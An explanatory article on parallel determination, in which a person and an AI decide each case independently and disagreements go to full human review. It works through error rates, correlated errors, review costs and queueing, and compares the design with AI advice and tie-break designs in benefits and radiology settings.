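# Parallel determinations: separate human and AI decisions with full review when they disagree

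## What the design is and how it differs from AI advice, appeal and spot checks

In a parallel determination, a person and an AI system each answer the same question about a case without seeing the other's answer. If the answers agree, the shared answer becomes the decision. If they differ, the case goes to a full review, in which one or more people decide it afresh and more thoroughly. The design suits organisations that must decide many similar cases one at a time, such as benefit claims or screening X-rays.

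Suppose a woman resigns from a warehouse job and claims unemployment benefit. She writes that the brakes on her forklift were failing and that her manager ignored her complaints. The employer replies that she left without giving a reason. In this invented scheme, a worker who resigns can receive benefit only if she had good cause. An officer reads the claim form, the employer's reply and two emails, decides she had good cause and enters "grant". An AI system has processed the same documents and produced an answer that the officer cannot see. If that answer is also "grant", the office pays the claim without further review. If it is "deny", the claim goes to two senior officers. They ask the employer for the forklift's maintenance log, find that a mechanic reported the brakes a week before the woman resigned, and grant the claim.

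The disagreement gave the office a reason to spend two hours of senior staff time on this file rather than another, but it did not show who was right. If the officer and the AI had both answered "deny", the woman would have received a refusal, and nobody would have asked for the log.

### The procedure

1. The office puts one question to both deciders, with one list of possible answers. An officer who asks whether the claimant had good cause, and an AI that predicts whether a refusal would survive an appeal, can differ without either being mistaken.
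2. Both work from the same file. If the officer telephones the claimant, a note of the call goes into the AI's copy before the AI answers.
3. The system stores both answers before it shows either of them to anyone.
4. Software compares the answers by a rule that the office wrote beforehand. For "grant" or "deny" the rule is trivial; for sums of money or written findings it takes some thought.
5. Matching answers go out as the decision. Differing answers go to full review.

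Determinations are "parallel" when the officer and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, even if they decide at different times. An AI can work through a thousand files overnight, before any officer arrives, as long as its answers stay hidden until the officers have given theirs. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements in which participants were more accurate if they answered before seeing a wrong AI assessment than if they answered after seeing it.

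The requirement of equal evidence is more debatable. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) relays an argument that people and machines gain most from pooling their decisions when each has information the other lacks, with machines drawing on digital data and people on experience. An officer keeps that experience whatever the file contains, so giving both deciders the same file does not remove this advantage. But if only one of them has read the employer's reply, a disagreement may reflect only a gap in the file, and an expensive review is then spent finding a missing document, which a clerk could have done.

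### Four outcomes

When a question has only two possible answers, every case falls into one of four groups. The percentages below are based on *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
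| Human right | They agree and the decision is correct (56%) | They disagree and the case goes to review (13%) |
| Human wrong | They disagree and the case goes to review (21%) | They agree and the decision is wrong (10%) |

Berger and colleagues report that only the AI was right in 21% of cases, only the human was right in 13%, and the AI's overall accuracy was 77%. The other two cells follow by subtraction. Both were right in 56% of cases (77 minus 21), and both were wrong in 10% (23 minus 13). These are averages over very different tasks, so a benefits office should not expect the same numbers.

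On a yes-or-no question, the human and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right, so review can correct only those cases. When both are wrong, they have given the same answer, and that answer becomes the decision. The share of all cases that end this way is the joint error, written *b*, and it is the lowest error rate the design can achieve. Even a review that never made a mistake would leave 10% of these decisions wrong, against 23% for the AI alone and 31% for the human alone. With more than two possible answers, the two can also be wrong in different ways (one sets a payment too low, the other too high). That disagreement does trigger a review, so only identical mistakes count towards *b*.

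An office that runs the system cannot see this table, only whether the two answers match. Some matching pairs are correct decisions and others are joint errors. To estimate the proportion of each, someone must also fully review a random sample of agreed cases, a check known as an agreed-case audit.

### Kinds of error and the threshold

Refusing a claimant who is entitled and paying one who is not are different mistakes, but a single accuracy figure combines them. Sensitivity and specificity measure them separately. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, defined sensitivity as the probability of a correct diagnosis in positive cases and specificity as the same probability in negative ones. If 700 of 1,000 claimants are entitled and the officer grants 630 of those claims, the officer's sensitivity is 90%. If the officer refuses 240 of the other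 300, specificity is 80%. Overall accuracy is 87%, which does not show that 70 people were wrongly refused and 60 were wrongly paid. The joint error also consists of shared wrongful refusals and shared wrongful grants, and an office should count the two separately.

Many AI systems produce a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. The threshold is the score above which the output counts as a yes. If the forklift claim scores 0.62, a threshold of 0.5 gives "grant", which matches the officer's answer, so the claim is granted without review. A threshold of 0.7 gives "deny" and sends the claim to review. Lowering the threshold can raise the AI's sensitivity but lower its specificity, and raising it does the reverse. Managers can't set a threshold for their staff in this way, and Berger and colleagues point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that it may be hard to train people to make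 one kind of error rather than another.

### Five designs that resemble it

The usual label for these arrangements, "human in the loop", is too broad to tell them apart. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines such a human as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", which covers parallel determination and most of its alternatives. The arrangements are easier to distinguish by what the human has seen and what triggers a further review.

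| Design | What the human sees before answering | What prompts a further look | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel determination | The file | The two answers differ | Mistakes that both deciders make, and mistakes in review |
| AI advice | The file and the AI's answer | Nothing; the same person resolves any conflict | Bad advice accepted, good advice rejected |
| AI decision with human appeal | The file, the AI's decision and the objection | An affected party appeals | Mistakes that nobody contests |
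| Escalation when the AI is unsure | The file, in uncertain cases only | The AI's confidence is low | Mistakes made with high confidence |
| Human check of every AI output | The AI's answer, and as much of the file as the checker opens | The checker objects | Mistakes that the checker waves through |
| Blind check on a sample | The file, in sampled cases only | A random draw | Most mistakes outside the sample |

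AI advice is the most common of these. In one variant, the person answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Until the person sees the AI's answer, this variant is identical to a parallel determination, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ in who settles a disagreement. Under AI advice, an officer who has written "grant" must judge whether the AI's "deny" is a good reason to reconsider. In a parallel determination, someone else reviews the case in full, and the officer has no further part in it.

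Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue for letting the AI decide first and bringing in a human only on appeal. This saves money because most cases never reach a person. It also has an advantage over parallel determination, because the appellant can supply facts that were in neither the file nor the model. Their example is a kidney patient in Hawaii, whose distance from the mainland might justify an exception to the ordinary ranking. But someone must notice the mistake and have the means and motive to contest it. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest free "appeal assistants" for people who would struggle to object. An overpaid claimant has no motive to appeal, although another party may have one. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how employers as well as claimants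 in Colorado can appeal an unemployment decision, which an administrative law judge then hears. An office could also keep such a right of appeal alongside parallel determinations.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes escalation by confidence and checking every output in its summary of common patterns. In escalation by confidence, people take over the cases that the machine cannot handle reliably. This spares people most of the first readings, and it may be the better choice for a well-calibrated system (one whose confidence matches how often it is right). Its weakness is that no human sees the machine's confident mistakes. A parallel determination catches such a mistake whenever the officer answers correctly and the review upholds the officer, but it requires a human to read every case.

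A human who checks every output also handles every case, but starts from the machine's answer, which stands unless the checker acts. When the checker can only let the process run or stop it, Chiodo and colleagues expect particular trouble from fatigue, a lack of courage to intervene, and automation bias, the tendency to go along with whatever a machine proposes.

Like parallel determinations, blind checks on a sample keep the human and AI decisions separate, but their purpose is to estimate how often the AI is wrong. They do not protect the individual claimant, whose file will probably not be selected. Many random audits are not blind. Colorado's quality teams, for example, review a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter, according to Magesh and colleagues, and they have to read each decision because they assess its reasoning as well as its result.

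### From double reading to the confirmation tree

"Parallel determination" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Radiologists use the term "independent second reader", and examiners use "double marking". Both practices began with two human assessors.

In radiology, independent double reading grew out of a study by Yerushalmy that was meant to compare four kinds of chest X-ray for finding tuberculosis, but also showed how inconsistent the readers were. Five specialists read the films independently. From the same 1,256 full-size films, one specialist picked out 50 as positive and another picked out 100. On a first reading, one of the specialists missed 22% of the films they called positive on a second reading some months later. When two readings of a person's films agreed, Yerushalmy treated that person's status as clear on the available evidence. When they differed, he regarded it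 as undetermined and turned to further readings. A note by Francis Weber of the US Tuberculosis Control Division, published just before the article, passed on a suggestion that at least two people read every survey film independently. Few took it up at the time. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) attributes this partly to doubts about feasibility and partly to arguments over what radiologists' expertise consisted in. Breast screening is the major exception. According to the news site Diagnostic Imaging, British centres use two readers, with arbitration when they differ.

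Andersen and colleagues proposed giving one of the two decisions to an AI. In their *Confirmation trees* (2023), a human expert and an AI each decide, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second expert breaks the tie if they do not. They wanted to use accurate algorithms where people object to leaving decisions to them or the law restricts it, and under this rule a human expert has always approved the outcome. They tested it on the diagnosis of malignant skin lesions. A follow-up, *In search for complementarity*, called the design a "hybrid confirmation tree" and added tests on detecting faked videos and predicting reoffending. The two 2026 papers by Berger and colleagues extended the tests further, and in *Beyond AI advice* the tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets.

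### A tie-break is not a full review

When the first expert and the AI disagree in a confirmation tree, a second expert decides the case, and that answer is final. This tie-break is the lightest form of review, and on a yes-or-no question it amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine. In the forklift case, the senior officers instead gathered new evidence.

Much of the evidence on parallel determinations comes from simulated tie-breaks. In both 2026 papers, the researchers took judgements that people had already made on their own, paired those people in different combinations, and used the second person's answer wherever the first had disagreed with the AI. The second person had no extra time or documents and did not know there was a dispute. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues found that these tie-breakers were correct in 71% of the disputes in which the AI was right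 and 47% of those in which the first human was right. Weighted by the shares in the table above, that is about 62%, compared with about 69% for people across all cases in the same data. Disputed cases seem to be harder than ordinary ones, so an office has to measure the error rate of review, *r*, on escalated cases alone rather than infer it from its reviewers' general accuracy. A full review with fresh evidence might well do better than 62%, at a higher cost per case, but a simulated tie-break cannot show by how much.

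## Working out the errors and the cost before adopting it

An office can estimate how many wrong decisions a parallel determination would produce, and how much staff time it would take, before using it on real claims. It needs five numbers. The first three are the officer's error rate *e_H*, the AI's error rate *e_A* and the joint error *b*. The office measures these on a sample of past claims that the officer and the AI have both decided separately, and whose correct answers it has established. The other two are the full review's error rate on escalated cases, *r*, and the staff time a full review takes, *k*, measured in ordinary first readings. If an ordinary first reading takes 24 minutes, the two hours that senior staff spent on the forklift claim make *k* equal to 5.

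### The formulas

Take a yes-or-no question. The officer is wrong on a share *e_H* of all cases, and on a share *b* the AI is wrong as well, so the officer alone is wrong on *e_H* − *b*. In the same way, the AI alone is wrong on *e_A* − *b*. Those are the cases on which the two disagree, so the disagreement rate is

*D* = *e_H* + *e_A* − 2*b*

A wrong decision can come about in two ways. Either both deciders make the mistake, or they disagree and the review gets it wrong:

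final error = *b* + *rD*

Every case takes one reading by the officer, and a share *D* of cases takes a review on top:

staff cost per case = 1 + *kD*

This formula counts only staff time. Running the AI adds a cost to every case. For a tie-break, where *k* is 1, the formula reduces to one person plus the chance of a disagreement, which is the formula Berger and colleagues derive in *The hybrid confirmation tree*.

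The joint error is the hardest of the five numbers to guess. If the errors are independent, it is simply *e_H* × *e_A*. If the officer and the AI tend to fail on the same cases, it is larger, and the error correlation, written ρ, measures by how much. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two lists of ones and zeros, in which a one marks a mistake:

*b* = *e_H* × *e_A* + ρ√(*e_H* × (1 − *e_H*) × *e_A* × (1 − *e_A*))

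The square root is the product of the two lists' standard deviations. Some values of ρ are impossible because *b* cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates. If the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, the AI and the officer can both be wrong on at most 1% of cases.

These formulas treat all errors alike. An office that cares about the difference between wrongful refusals and wrongful grants can run them separately for each.

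### Ten thousand claims

As an invented example, suppose an office decides 10,000 claims. The officer and the AI are each wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent. The review is wrong on 5% of the cases it receives, and each review takes as much work as five readings.

Both deciders are wrong on 100 claims. The officer alone is wrong on 900 and the AI alone on another 900, so 1,800 claims (18%) go to review. Reviewers get 90 of them wrong, which brings the total to 190 wrong decisions, or 1.9%. The staff do 10,000 first readings, and the reviews take as much work as another 9,000.

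| Arrangement | Claims reviewed | Wrong decisions | Staff time, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer alone | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two officers, with review | 1,800 | 190 | 29,000 |
| Officer and AI, with review | 1,800 | 190 | 19,000 |
| Officer and AI, with review, ρ = 0.5 | 900 | 595 | 14,500 |

The design takes nearly twice as much staff time as using one officer, and about a third less than using two. The extra 9,000 readings prevent 810 wrong decisions, so preventing each one takes about 11 readings, or four and a half hours of staff time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong decision harms the claimant and the office.

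A tie-break by a second officer would take far fewer readings than full review. If the second officer were also wrong on 10% of the disputed claims, the office would make 280 wrong decisions and need only 11,800 readings. Full review would prevent another 90 mistakes, at 80 extra readings each. On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first look at a dispute, though it is generous to assume that a second officer does as well on disputed claims as on ordinary ones.

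The saving against two human readers is close to what researchers have estimated in breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing one of the two readers with an AI at five British screening services. First-stage readings fell by 46%. Arbitrations, which settle disputed X-rays and, at some services, every suspected cancer, rose by 60%. With each arbitration counted as five readings, total reading time fell by 32%. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 readings.

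The figure of five is an assumption, which Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) also make in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. It may be far too high for some work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a service in which an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human check, and readers dealt with about 90% of them at least as fast as they read a routine mammogram. Many needed only a glance at the woman's earlier images. In a benefits office, five could easily be too low, since reviewers may have to write to an employer and read the reply. It is worth timing a few dozen reviews before relying on any value of *k*.

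### When both make the same mistakes

Suppose the officer and the AI are each still wrong on 10% of claims, but ρ is 0.5. The joint error rises from 1% to 5.5%. Disagreements halve, to 9%, and staff time falls to 14,500 readings. Wrong decisions more than triple, from 190 to 595.

To see why, suppose the officer alone gets one claim wrong and the AI alone gets another wrong. Both claims go to review, which will probably correct them. Now suppose the AI had instead made its mistake on the same claim as the officer. Each is as accurate as before, but they now agree on both claims, including the one they got wrong, so neither claim goes to review. The office does ten fewer readings but makes one more wrong decision. In general, each additional joint error removes two reviews and changes the number of final errors by 1 − 2*r*, which is an increase whenever the review is right more than half the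 time. Here, 450 additional joint errors multiplied by 0.9 give the 405 additional wrong decisions.

A manager who tracked only the number of disputes and the hours spent on them would think the system had improved. The disagreement rate alone can't show whether it has, because a rate of 9% would also arise if the officer and the AI were each wrong, independently, on only 4.7% of claims. The final error would then be below 0.7% instead of 5.95%. If the office knows both error rates, it can calculate the joint error as (*e_H* + *e_A* − *D*)/2. Otherwise it needs to audit cases where the officer and the AI agreed.

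A correlation of 0.5 between human and AI errors is probably pessimistic. The averages from *Beyond AI advice* (31% of human answers wrong, 23% of AI answers, 10% both) imply a ρ of about 0.15, although pooling ten tasks of unequal difficulty makes that figure rough. The errors of two AI systems can be more strongly correlated. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared which planted errors six AI reviewers detected in scientific papers, and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. But even a modest ρ of 0.15 raises the final error in the example to 3.1%, from 1.9% if the errors were independent.

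### How good the review has to be

The design makes fewer mistakes than the officer alone only if *b* + *rD* is less than *e_H*. Rearranged, that is a limit on the review's error rate:

to beat the officer alone, *r* < (*e_H* − *b*) / *D*

to beat the AI alone, *r* < (*e_A* − *b*) / *D*

The first limit is the share of disagreements in which the officer is wrong. Siding with the officer in every dispute would amount to letting the officer decide alone, so a review is useful only if it is wrong less often than that. The limit for the AI is the share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is wrong in every dispute, so the limits add up to 100%. Review beats both only if *r* is below the smaller limit, which is never more than 50%. When the officer and the AI are equally accurate, as in the example, both limits are 50%, whatever the correlation.

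*Beyond AI advice* shows how narrow the margin can be. The human was wrong in 21 of every 34 disputes and the AI in 13, so a tie-breaker had to err in fewer than 62% of disputes to improve on the human and in fewer than 38% to improve on the AI. The tie-breakers erred in about 38%. As the formula predicts, the final error was about 23%, clearly better than the human's 31% and level with the AI's 23%. Tie-breakers corrected the AI in nearly half of the disputes in which it was wrong, or 6% of all cases, and wrongly overruled it in another 6%.

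The same formulas give that system an expected final error of 19% if errors are independent and tie-breakers are as accurate on disputes as on other cases. Shared mistakes and harder disputed cases eliminated the expected advantage over the AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets, including a set of rearrest predictions where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people.

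### What happens as the AI improves

A better AI makes the whole system more accurate but also harder to justify. Only the AI's error rate changes in the table. The officer's error rate stays at 10%, the review's stays at 5%, and the errors remain independent.

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions, AI alone | Wrong decisions, parallel determination | Staff time, in readings | To beat the AI, review must err on fewer than |
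|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 190 | 19,000 | 50% of disputes |
| 5% | 500 | 120 | 17,000 | 32% |
| 2% | 200 | 78 | 15,800 | 16% |
| 1% | 100 | 64 | 15,400 | 8.3% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 57 | 15,200 | 4.3% |

At an AI error rate of 1%, there are 1,080 disputes, and the officer is wrong in 990 of them. A review that is wrong 5% of the time corrects about 86 of the 90 mistakes that only the AI made, but it also overturns the AI in about 50 cases where the AI was right. The office gets 36 more decisions right than it would with the AI alone, and each of these takes about 430 readings. When the AI was wrong on 10% of claims, each additional correct decision took 23 readings.

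The design's advantage over the officer alone grows as AI improves. The better AI prevents more of the officer's mistakes and triggers fewer reviews, so each prevented mistake takes about 6 readings instead of 11. The design should therefore become more attractive to an office that now relies on officers, and less attractive to one that could lawfully let the AI decide.

With a perfect AI, all 1,000 disputes would be the officer's mistakes, and a review that errs on 5% of them would turn 50 correct answers into wrong ones. Review can do more harm than good even with an imperfect AI, especially if its errors are correlated with the officer's. At an AI error rate of 1%, a correlation (ρ) of 0.15 lowers the highest review error rate at which review still helps from 8.3% to 4.6%, so a review that errs on 5% of disputes does slightly more harm than good. An office may still want a person involved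 in every decision, for legal reasons or to keep the public's trust, even when this no longer improves accuracy.

### Disputed cases are harder

The reviewers' usual error rate will nearly always underestimate *r*. The officer and the AI agree on most of the easy cases, so the cases that reach the reviewers are harder than usual.

This made a difference of about seven percentage points in *Beyond AI advice*. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap in a system that passes cases from a cheap AI model to a stronger one, GPT-6 Astra. The stronger model was right on 94.4% of the items the cheap model was confident about, and on 75.0% of the 1,106 items it was not confident about. Those 1,106 items were selected by low confidence rather than by disagreement between a person and a machine, but both methods filter out easy cases.

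If the review in the example is wrong on 25% of disputes instead of 5%, wrong decisions rise from 190 to 550. That is still far fewer than the officer would make alone. But with the AI that errs on only 1% of claims, the design with this weaker review would produce 280 wrong decisions, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

*r* also changes when the AI changes, so an office that replaces its AI has to measure *r* again. The tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* did much better in disputes where the AI was right than in those where the first human was right. A better AI is right in more of the disputes, which changes *r* even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

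### More than two possible answers

When the question is which of four payment bands a claimant belongs in, two wrong answers still go to review if they differ. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) relies on this in a system where two AI models transcribe old French medical directories and a person settles their differences. If the models' errors were independent, at rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both would be wrong on at most 0.4% of entries, and they should make the same mistake on even fewer.

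To adapt the formulas, let *w* be the share of cases that the human and the AI both get wrong, and *s* the fraction of those in which they give the same wrong answer. Then *b* = *sw* and *D* = *e_H* + *e_A* − *w* − *sw*. For a yes-or-no question, *s* is 1 and these reduce to the original formulas.

In the example *w* is 1%. If the three wrong bands were equally likely to be chosen, *s* would be one third and wrong decisions would fall from 190 to 127. Usually one wrong answer is more likely than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested AI models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. With *s* at 0.87, the example gives 178 wrong decisions, only slightly fewer than the 190 for a yes-or-no decision. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same fraction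 to measure shared error and reports that it is higher among more accurate models. Both results compare AI models with each other, and an officer may well tend to make different mistakes, but it would be rash to rely on extra answer options to expose shared errors.

### Queues for a fixed review team

Counting every review as five readings makes sense if an office can buy reviewing by the hour, but most offices have only a few senior people to do it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise models with a fixed price per human review because, when the team is fixed, every case that joins the queue also delays the cases behind it.

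Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result of queueing theory that gives the size of the delay for a single team whose cases arrive at random:

average wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

*u* is the share of the team's time spent on reviews, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. If the 10,000 claims are spread over 50 weeks and errors are independent, each week brings 200 claims and 36 disputes. Two senior officers review each file together, which takes an hour on average, and they have 40 hours a week for reviews, so *u* is 90%. If *c* is 1, a file waits nine working hours before they open it.

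If the disagreement rate rises from 18% to 19%, the result of the staff-cost formula rises only from 1.90 to 1.95 readings per claim, but the average wait more than doubles, to 19 hours. At 20%, the reviewers have no spare capacity and the wait grows without limit. Uneven review times lengthen the wait at every disagreement rate, because one file that takes all day delays every file behind it.

Beyond that point the backlog keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates each week's backlog as the previous week's backlog plus the new review work, minus the team's capacity, with a minimum of zero. With disagreement at 22%, 44 files arrive each week and 40 leave, so 200 are waiting after 50 weeks. A new dispute then waits five weeks, which is the backlog divided by the weekly output. An office can include delay in its cost estimate by deciding how many readings a week of delay is worth, then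 multiplying that number by *D* and by the average wait in weeks. Shared errors shorten the wait too. With ρ at 0.5, only 18 files arrive each week, and the average wait is under an hour.

Total staff time can therefore fall while the reviewers' own load grows. In the study by Warren and colleagues, just one centre limited arbitration to disagreements. Replacing the second reader with an AI there halved first-stage readings, from 46,038 to 23,019, but raised arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. As Kelly and colleagues point out, some British services let radiographers read X-rays but not arbitrate, so the staff whose time is saved in the first stage may be unable to help with the second.

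Other systems can limit their reviewers' workload by sending them fewer cases. The model in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) admits a post for human review only when the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed outweighs the delay its review would cause. A parallel determination cannot do this, because every disagreement goes to review. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, includes refusal by default among the options when reviewers cannot keep up. In a benefits office, that would deny entitled claimants their benefits because of a staff shortage, while having reviewers hurry instead would raise *r*.

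The office therefore has to plan its review staffing and estimate *D* together, leaving a margin in case the estimate is wrong. In the example, staffing 50 hours of review a week instead of 40 would cut the average wait at 19% disagreement from 19 hours to about three.

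## Choosing between separate decisions, AI advice and either one alone

An office that now relies on its officers would probably consider AI advice first, because advice needs no second person. The formulas for parallel determinations cannot predict how accurate officers will be with AI advice, since that depends on how they respond to it. Most of the direct evidence comes from the two 2026 reanalyses by Berger and colleagues. *The hybrid confirmation tree* compares a tie-break design with a panel of three people, and *Beyond AI advice* compares the tie-break design with AI advice.

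### Replacing one person on a panel

In a three-person majority vote, two people decide each case and a third settles any difference between them. The tie-break design puts an AI in the place of the second person. Suppose that each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. Subtracting the formulas that Berger and colleagues give for the two designs leaves

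gain from using the AI = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *p*)

The factor 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the chance that the other two people disagree, which is the only time the replaced vote matters. The swap therefore helps whenever the AI is more accurate than the average person. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the swap adds about four percentage points to the group's accuracy.

The researchers then simulated the swap on six published datasets.

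| Task | Cases | People | AI | Gain over majority vote, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, magnified images | 100 | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Spotting faked videos | 54 | 132 online participants | Winner of a detection contest | 7.9 |
| Predicting rearrest | 1,000 | 400 online participants | Regression on age and prior crimes | 2.3 |
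| Geopolitical forecasts, 2023 data | 52 | 111 online participants | Statistical forecasting model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical forecasts, 2025 data | 422 | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |

The tie-break design also used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the majority vote. It was more accurate than even 15-person majority votes. Adding people to a panel helps little when they make the same mistakes, and in five of the six datasets people's answers matched each other more closely than they matched the AI's. The researchers had set each AI's threshold to suit the tie-break design, which could have exaggerated its advantage, but the gains remained when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others.

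However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tie-break design in all six datasets. Adding an accurate AI improves a panel of people, but two less accurate people can still outvote it. These results are a good reason to replace one human reader with an AI where two people already read every case, but they give no accuracy-based reason to add people to an AI that could decide alone.

### Why tie-breaks beat advice

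Berger and colleagues compared simulated tie-breaks with AI advice using ten datasets in which some people had answered unaided and some, often the same people, had answered with the AI's advice. Across all ten datasets pooled together, the tie-breaks were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than advised people. The gain ranged from almost nothing for judging the tone of beer reviews to 6.6 points for spotting fake hotel reviews. In four datasets the margin of error included zero, so the pooled result is more certain than most of the separate ones.

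The design required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, with an average of 34%. Each additional correct decision therefore took about eight extra human readings.

The two arrangements differ in what happens after a disagreement. When only the AI was right, advised people adopted its answer 34% of the time, while tie-breakers supported it 71% of the time. When only the person was right, advised people kept their answer 80% of the time, while tie-breakers supported it 47% of the time. The results below apply these rates to 100 average cases, in which the person and the AI are both right in 56 and both wrong in 10.

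| Arrangement | Correct where only the AI was right (21 cases) | Correct where only the person was right (13 cases) | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 13 | 69 |
| AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 73.5 |
| Tie-break | 14.9 | 6.1 | 77 |
| AI alone | 21 | 0 | 77 |

The gap between tie-break and advice is 3.5 points here rather than 4.45 because the table uses rounded averages. AI advice is better than tie-breaks at protecting correct human answers but much worse at correcting human mistakes. At these rates, tie-breaks are more accurate when the AI is right in more than about 47% of disputes, and in the ten datasets it was right in 62%. An office whose officers are right in most disputes might do better with advice.

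### Discrimination and willingness to accept advice

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to favour one answer. Here the person has to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The hit rate is the share of correct conflicting advice that the person adopts (34%), and the false-alarm rate is the share of incorrect conflicting advice that the person adopts (20%). Two numbers summarise them:

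discrimination *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

response bias *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A *d′* of zero means the person cannot tell good advice from bad. The person tends to reject advice if *c* is positive and accept it if *c* is negative.

The average rates give advised people a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a *d′* of about 0.48 and a *c* of about −0.31. They were hardly any better at telling when the AI was right, and nearly all of their advantage came from siding more often with an AI that was usually right. If advised people had accepted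 advice as readily as tie-breakers did, without getting better at judging it, they would have been right in 76.7 cases out of 100, compared with 77 for the tie-break.

This estimate is rough because it averages over ten different tasks, but it suggests that an office could gain much of the benefit without a second person if it could persuade officers to accept more of the AI's advice. However, officers who accept nearly all of the advice add little to the AI's own answer, and they will also accept its mistakes if the AI gets worse.

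The best arrangement depends on how accurate the person and the AI are alone. When both are very accurate, as with book reviews (88% for people, 84% for the AI), a second person who breaks ties is rarely wrong, so people advised by the AI would need to be far better at telling good advice from bad to do as well. When the AI is far more accurate than people, accepting most of its advice works better than asking another person to break ties. The model's predictions of which arrangement would do better were correct in 37 of 41 comparisons.

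People were much less accurate than the AI at judging the hotel reviews, at 51% against 87%. Having them settle disagreements would therefore be little better than tossing a coin, and the parallel design would be right about 70% of the time if human and AI errors were independent. That is still better than people did when shown only the AI's answer, which they mostly ignored. But it is 6.0 points below the accuracy of people who saw the answer together with the AI's accuracy, and 4.1 points below that of people who saw it with a heatmap of influential words. It is also 1.2 points below that of people who saw the answer with example reviews, though this difference is within the margin of error. Even the best of these groups seems to have been about ten points less accurate than the AI alone.

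Berger and colleagues group those three conditions with others in which the AI explained its answer. Across the whole group, the tie-break was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. But in three of those 11, participants saw highlighted words or examples but not the AI's answer, so they could hardly have followed it. Without those three, the tie-break was more accurate in eight of 13.

Who broke the tie mattered more than whether the office used tie-breaks or advice. With a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of participants, tie-breaks beat advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. With one from the least accurate third, they did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. An office that can't spare good reviewers may therefore be better off with AI advice.

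### How far these results apply to a working office

Both studies simulated their tie-breaks from stored answers, so the tie-breakers did not know they were settling a dispute. A reviewer who knows this may read more carefully, or may guess which answer came from the AI and defer to it. Either behavior would change the 71% and 47% figures.

The figures for advice are uncertain too. In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to use differences between the groups to infer how often people changed their minds. In several others, people gave an answer and could then revise it, and answering first may have made them less willing to change their minds. Officers who see the AI's answer first might accept more of its advice, both good and bad.

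Only 150 of the 1,229 participants were medical specialists judging cases in their own field. The rest were mostly members of the public recruited online. In the four medical datasets, the gain over AI advice was 1.1 to 4.7 points. That range is probably a better guide for trained staff than the hotel review result.

Most of the AI systems are also old. The one for hotel reviews was a simple classifier based on which words appeared. The one for news headlines was ChatGPT 3.5, which was only 52% accurate, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. A benefits office would presumably send a case to review if the AI was unsure. Newer systems are more accurate on many tasks, which strengthens the case for using the AI alone at least as much as the case for tie-breaks.

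Breast screening has the most evidence from working systems. Studies in other fields have begun to use newer models. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and two people apply the same criteria to decide which papers belonged in a medical review. This is a necessary test of how well a model can do the reading, but an office also needs to know how well people settle the disputes.

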